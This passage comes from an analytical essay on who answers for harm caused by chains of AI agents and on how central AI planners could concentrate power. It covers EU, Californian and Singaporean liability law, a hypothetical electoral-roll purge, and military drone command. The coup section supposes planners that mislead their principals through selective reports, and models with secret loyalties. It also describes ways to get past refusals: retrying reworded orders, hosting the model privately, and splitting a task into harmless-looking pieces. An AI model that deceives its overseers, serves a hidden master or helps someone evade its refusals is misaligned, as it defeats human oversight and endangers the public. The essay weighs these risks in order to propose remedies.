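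OpenAI has a stricter rule about delegation. Before a model works on its own, it and the user should agree which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. It may create sub-agents only with explicit authorisation. If it delegates work, it must make sure that all sub-agents and third parties, and any sub-agents they use, keep to the same scope and obey requests to stop. The planner could ensure this for its own workers, but it can't control what happens inside the supplier. It is also unclear whether asking a supplier for a discount counts as delegating work.

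OpenAI's rules also bar a model from taking it upon itself to enforce the law, for example by whistleblowing. A booking agent that noticed the danger should raise it with the people it works for, and shouldn't report the supplier to a safety regulator. This avoids false accusations by thousands of agents, but a warning can go unheard outside the company that caused the problem.

Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always match it. The rules also don't settle who is liable. Anthropic describes itself as "ultimately responsible for Claude", but says that operators take on responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms.

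### Legal duties before an accident

The EU AI Act gives different duties to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The bicycle company could be both, since it built the planner on a rented model and also uses the planner. The model's developer has separate duties, in force since August 2025, which include documenting the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it.

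The Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. Providers must build in logging and a way for people to oversee the system. Deployers must put competent people in charge of that oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. So none of the companies in the case has to meet these duties in December 2026.

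Even after those dates, the high-risk rules may not cover this case. The high-risk list includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and negotiating the price of bicycle frames doesn't obviously belong on it. A planner that assigned tasks to the supplier's staff based on their past behaviour might count as high-risk, because that is a use in employment. If the AI were built into a welding machine, the amended Act wouldn't apply directly. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission can instead add safety requirements for such AI under the EU's machinery rules.

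The Act therefore sets out the duties of the provider and deployer of a given high-risk system. It helps less when three systems in a chain cause harm together and none is high-risk on its own. It mainly imposes duties backed by fines, and doesn't create a general right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims easier, but later withdrew it.

Singapore's government launched a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping end users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations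 remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework also covers organisations that use other companies' agents.

This would stop the supplier from disowning a rented booking agent. But making each organisation answer for its own agents leaves open how to divide responsibility between two organisations when the harm required both a demand from one company's agent and a bad decision by the other's.

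### Who pays the injured courier

The courier's simplest claim in the EU is that the bicycle was defective. Under product liability law, an injured person has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the weld was defective, the courier can claim from the company that sold the bicycle under its own name, or from the maker of the frame, without knowing that any agents were involved. The two companies can then argue about who should pay.

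The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends this approach to software. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) confirms that it covers AI systems and reduces the burden of proof for claimants. Following a correction in the Official Journal of the European Union in May, the directive applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, which date from 1985.

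The new rules can apply to older products if a company substantially modifies or updates them, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). This matters more for AI than for frames. If a developer substantially updates a model in January, the new rules could cover the planner built on it while the old rules still cover the cracked frame.

A claim against the software would still be difficult. The planner did what its manager asked, so a court might not consider it defective. A court would be more likely to find a defect in a booking agent that cancels safety inspections without asking, but its provider could argue that the supplier gave the agent too many permissions. The directive also covers only harm to people, so the bicycle company can't use it to recover the cost of recalling 500 bicycles and has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

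In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, set this rule, which took effect on 1 January 2026. If the courier sued there, neither company nor the model's developer could defend itself by saying that the agents had acted on their own.

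But AB 316 still allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. Defendants can also argue that others were at fault, so in a chain of agents each company can blame the next. The law gives no formula for dividing fault. A court might, for example, put 60% on the supplier, 30% on the bicycle company and 10% on the booking agent's provider.

Foreseeability is probably the biggest gap. The bicycle company can't claim that the AI acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen a request for a 5% discount leading to a cancelled inspection. That is close to Matthias's argument, and a court might accept it for the first such accident. After a few well-known cases, a company would find it much harder to argue that such an accident was unforeseeable.

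## The power of whoever directs the planner

A court can make a company pay an injured courier because the company, its bank and its staff will normally obey the court. A court has less power over someone who has enough obedient agents to do without other people's cooperation.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could let a very small group seize control of a country, even an established democracy. The people most likely to try are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They point out that even dictators today rely on military personnel and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate.

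Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this check. A leader could have a workforce of agents loyal only to that leader. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it seems to serve its users but serves someone else. Or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. A central planner makes a loyal workforce easier to direct, because whoever sets the planner's overall objective directs every agent below it. A secret loyalty in a popular planner model would reach every organisation that built on that model.

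For example, suppose a governor wants to remove 200,000 legitimate voters from the electoral roll because they will probably vote for the opposition. If each clerk can handle 400 files, the governor needs 500 clerks. If each clerk has an independent 1% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is 99.3%. If an AI planner and its agents handle the files and only five people know, the chance falls to 4.9%.

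The governor can succeed this way only if the agents obey, a few people are enough to run the operation, and nobody outside it can stop it in time.

### Would the agents obey?

Developers train current models to refuse some orders. *Claude's Constitution* makes the same historical point about soldiers, officials and employees, and tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately. But the document doesn't fully cover some of Anthropic's specialised models, and other developers have their own rules.

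Copies of one model tend to decide alike. If the model recognises the purge, all 500 copies may refuse, and the governor can't replace them one at a time, as would be possible with clerks. If the model doesn't recognise it, possibly no copy will refuse.

The governor can also reword a refused order and try again. If a model complies with an unlawful order 2% of the time, and each new wording is an independent attempt, the chance of success within 100 attempts is 87%. Unlike a clerk, a fresh agent wouldn't remember the earlier requests. A company hosting the model might notice 99 refusals in its logs, but it wouldn't see them if the governor ran the model on government computers.

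A planner can make refusal less likely by dividing the work. For example, one worker compares addresses with records of people who have moved, another writes letters asking voters to confirm where they live, and a third marks the voters who don't reply. Each task is ordinary election work. Only the planner knows that the letters go mainly to opposition districts, so the planner most needs to be able to refuse.

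Refusing an order is also different from reporting it. The clerks in the example stop the purge by talking to a journalist, but OpenAI's rules bar its models from whistleblowing on their own initiative. The agents that Zarov and colleagues trained almost never took part in harm, but in some scenarios they nearly stopped alerting outsiders. A population of agents could therefore refuse the governor's order without the public hearing about it.

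*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November 2026 in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The agents therefore might not obey the governor, but the public can't rely on them to refuse harmful orders either. People were also an imperfect safeguard, since many have carried out terrible orders.

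### Could a few people manage alone?

Language models are well suited to paperwork such as changing an electoral roll. Holding a capital city also takes people to guard buildings, repair power lines and arrest opponents. Drones and robots can do some of this work, but people still have to maintain and supply them.

Research needs fewer people than it did. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued the use of its research agents in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This shows how much work agents now do, but not how few people could run the company. The AI Security Institute wrote in its letter that AI companies are using AI to build their next models. In a passage that Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, the institute calls it "highly uncertain" how far this will go (transcribed in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

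A smaller group also depends more on each of its members. If only one engineer knows how to keep the governor's planner running, that engineer can stop the purge by walking out, which none of the 500 clerks could have done alone. The governor would therefore want to automate the engineer's job too.

### Could anyone stop them?

The opposition can use agents too, for example to compare the old roll with the new one and contact anyone missing from the new one. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Davidson also discussed using AI to preserve checks and balances. Using agents this way works best if the opposition's models are about as good as the governor's, so it would be less effective if the governor had exclusive access to the best models.

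Courts can intervene only if they find out in time. If 1,000 agents each process one file per minute, they can finish all 200,000 in three hours and 20 minutes. A judge could still restore the voters to the rolls before election day, so speed matters less if the harm is reversible and somebody notices it.

A court also relies on people to carry out its orders. It could order a cloud company to cut off a governor who rents computers, but it has less leverage over a national leader who owns the data centres and commands the police. The danger therefore seems greatest when the person directing the planner already controls both the data centres and the police. The head of an AI company may have better models than any government, but still needs electricity, chips and a country that lets the company operate. The company head might get around this by using secret loyalties to influence the government's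 own AI agents.

### The case for one planner

The single log that helps people trace blame also helps them see how power is used. An auditor can read the top-level goal of the governor's planner, see which districts received letters, and halt the work with one control. A company's owners can likewise look up the purpose of all their agents in one system.

Suppose that 1,000 residents each tell an agent to challenge voters who look suspicious, and the agents flood the election office with false challenges. An investigator may have to get logs from all 1,000 people, and some agents may run on computers abroad. Perhaps nobody intended the overall result, and no single person can stop it.

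This argument for central planning is good where independent oversight already exists, but much weaker where the governor decides who may read the log. Putting all the records and the stop control in one place helps an auditor whom the governor can't dismiss, but it also leaves a corrupt governor with fewer places to take over.

### When the planner replaces its principal's aims

The person who seems to direct a planner may not control it. A principal with 10,000 agents learns about them mostly from the planner's reports. A planner with aims of its own could choose what to report, give more compute to the branches that serve those aims, and describe the results in terms the principal likes.

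A comment on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that people who attempt a coup with AI would make this more likely, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use humans to control it at the same time. The comment also grants that if AI systems took over a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order, that would be evidence of their obedience, but the plotters would only find out afterwards.

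If a planner makes 100 proposals a day and the principal approves them all, the planner is in effect choosing the goals, even if it never rebels. A principal could test for this by rejecting some proposals and checking whether the planner drops them or brings them back under another name.

Training a planner to obey makes it more useful to a corrupt principal, while training it to act on its own judgement makes it more likely to override a legitimate one. As with workers, letting the planner object and pause, but not choose a different goal, would reduce both risks. It could decline to purge the roll and say why, but it shouldn't start a campaign against the governor. But a planner that stops essential work can do a lot of harm, so somebody has to be able to replace it quickly.

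### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What somebody would need to misuse the planner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate offices for setting goals, allocating resources and monitoring | Help from all three offices | One person may appoint all three heads |
| Several people approve changes to the top-level goal | Enough approvers to agree | A vague goal may never need changing |
| Agents refuse unlawful goals | A model that complies | The planner can hide the purpose |
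| Competing planners | A way to defeat or win over the others | They may share a model, or start a race |
| Limits on population size | More time, or a way to split the work | A count says little about the possible harm |

For the electoral roll, the legislature could define what a valid correction is, the election office could grant access to the files, and an outside auditor could run the monitors. The auditor would see that the letters were going to opposition districts, even though each task looked normal. But whoever runs the planner each day still makes many smaller decisions about goals. And if all three offices rely on agents with the same secret loyalty, they are not really separate.

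Requiring several approvals works if the approvers are independent. Suppose each of five approvers has a 10% chance of accepting an unlawful goal. If three must agree, the chance that the goal passes is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single approver. If all five must agree, the chance falls to 0.001%, but one absent approver can block a lawful change. If each approver is absent 10% of the time, at least one is absent 41% of the time. If the governor can dismiss all five, the chance that an unlawful goal passes may rise back to near 10% or higher.

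The approvers also need to see more than the wording of the goal, because "Keep the electoral roll accurate" could describe both an honest correction and the purge. Large changes in the planner's permissions, budget and targets should need approval too. But people shouldn't have to approve so many changes that they stop reading, a risk illustrated by the tired participants in He and colleagues' study.

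Refusal by the agents works even when every human in charge is corrupt. But an agent must judge what is lawful from facts that the governor may have supplied. Laws also differ between countries, and a leader with enough support can change them. A narrow rule against removing voters without evidence is easier for an agent to apply than a general duty to protect democracy. Even that rule has no effect if the governor switches to a model that wasn't trained to follow it, so the company or office that supplies the computers should control which models can run on them.

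Competing planners can help if one has the job of checking another. For example, an independent election commission could have its own planner, with its own copy of the voter roll. But if the planners compete to gain power, each director has a reason to drop safeguards that slow the work down. Agent markets don't automatically prevent one person from gaining too much power, because a rich buyer could hire most of the agents.

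Combining remedies is most useful when they fail for different reasons. A secret loyalty could defeat both refusal and a second planner built on the same model, but a human auditor could still notice the letters. If the auditor were corrupt, a model could still refuse.

### Limiting the number of agents

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (September 2026), the management researcher Tom Davenport called for large swarms of agents to be outlawed. He does not oppose agents in general. According to MIT Sloan, he and his co-author Bean had earlier predicted that agents would handle most transactions in many large business processes within five years.

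A limit on the number of agents would mainly slow down whoever directs them. OpenAI's successful Navier–Stokes group used at most about 880,000 agent-hours. With a limit of 100 agents, the same amount of work would take 8,800 hours, or about a year. If somebody were using the agents to attack a government, the delay would give other people much more time to notice and respond.

The number of agents is a poor measure of risk. A thousand agents that read bicycle prices are less dangerous than one agent that can delete voters from the electoral roll. A limit on the number of agents would also get weaker as models improved, because one faster agent could replace ten slow ones. And a company could get around the limit by dividing 1,000 agents among ten subsidiaries.

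A law would also have to define "swarm". The agents in OpenAI's 4,000 attempts at mathematical problems mostly worked alone, but one company directed them all. A rule that counts agents under common control would include them, while a rule that counts agents that communicate with each other would not.

Governments could instead limit the compute and permissions under one person's direction, and require outside approval above a threshold. Compute is harder to disguise than the number of agents, since it takes chips and electricity, but it is an imperfect measure because more efficient models do more with the same chips. A sensible rule would put permissions first, because an agent that can change an electoral roll or fire a weapon needs oversight even if it works alone.

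### Military command

Armed forces are the hardest case for these remedies. They need quick decisions and a clear chain of command, and their agents may be able to kill people. Soldiers are also among the people whose refusal matters most in a coup.

The United States is bringing its military drones under more central control. In July 2026, the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself) created a "single joint integrator" for all its unmanned and autonomous programmes through *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that the office takes authority away from the military services.

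Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities" and that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Combining these functions would centralise power rather than separate the people who set goals from those who provide the resources. Hegseth's reason is that the war in Ukraine showed the value of adapting quickly. The plan would also decentralise some power by moving some decisions and money closer to frontline units.

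*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets out the next steps. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, and outside approval of this sort limits whoever directs a planner. But according to the memo, if Congress doesn't legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The secretary can delegate only existing powers, so how much Congress could withhold depends on how broad those powers are.

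The command is an organisation of people, but the Pentagon is also developing a central planner. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that would let a commander state the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in ordinary language, which machines would then carry out. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that by November the department had advanced the programme, which lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Max Strasiser, who helps lead the project setting up the new command, also manages the department's unmanned systems.

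Companies in other countries are working on this too. The Israeli drone maker Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*.

Neither Pentagon announcement gives a maximum number of vehicles per operator. If an operator directs 100 drones and each needs a decision every five minutes, the operator has three seconds for each decision. The operator would have to set the objective and leave most of the choices to software. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helped launch the challenge, says the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. That would be hard with 100 drones unless the software's summaries are very good.

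Such a system also reduces the number of people who can refuse. If 100 pilots receive an order to fire on a crowd of protesters, each can decide not to. If one operator directs all the aircraft, only that person can refuse, unless the software has been built to refuse such orders.

An army could train its agents to refuse unlawful orders, just as many armies already require soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful ones. But a drone may not know whether a building is a barracks or a school, and an enemy could exploit the drone's rules by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Fixed limits may be more reliable. For example, the drones' weapons could stay locked while the drones are inside their own country, unless an authority outside the command also approves their use.

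Waiting for several people to approve each shot would be too slow against incoming missiles. Those people could instead approve the goal, area, types of target and time limit beforehand, and the operator would have to act within those limits. Shared approval has a military precedent, since the US already requires two people to act together in parts of its handling of nuclear weapons. Competing planners look less attractive here, because two groups of armed drones that don't share a plan might attack each other.

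International rules are at an early stage. At a Geneva conference that ended on 21 November, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The parties will decide later whether to make it binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from countries including the US and Russia was enough to block negotiations on a binding treaty. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

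The drafters will have to decide how a central planner fits their definitions. UN guidance that Jurist cites describes autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Suppose an operator tells 1,000 drones to stop every vehicle on a road. If that instruction counts as selecting the targets, the drones might fall outside the definition even though no human has looked at any of the vehicles. Rules for weapons in war may also do little to stop a leader from using the same drones against protesters at home.

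### What governments mean by human control

Britain, the United States and China all supported human control of AI in November 2026. Their statements are mainly about keeping humans in charge of machines, so a leader with sole control of a million agents could satisfy much of what they said. How concentrated power is depends on which humans are in charge and who can overrule them.

On 30 November, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency next year. The first is that "AI does what we want" and that people can notice when it goes wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force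 for good.

The statement doesn't define "we" or specify whether control means approving important actions beforehand or only being able to stop them. Burnham says that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which partly answers the question of which humans would have control. But a governor who purges the electoral roll may also have been elected. The guardrail on independent checks would help more if it covered the people who use AI as well as the developers.

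Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of the agreement with China on television after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent considered the agreement one of the trip's major achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). In the wording quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), humans should always be involved in military decisions, and superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

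This leaves open what counts as a major action and what a human must do to be involved. A person who spends one minute approving a summary of 500 planned strikes is involved in some sense. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks.

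In China's own account, which was broader and not limited to military decisions, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). That phrase doesn't specify who should have control or how another country could check. A government can show visitors an operator at a screen, but the visitors can't easily tell whether that person understands the planner's proposals or ever rejects one.

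Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. To deal with central planners, the standards would need to cover how many agents one person may direct without outside approval, what those agents may do, and who else can stop them.
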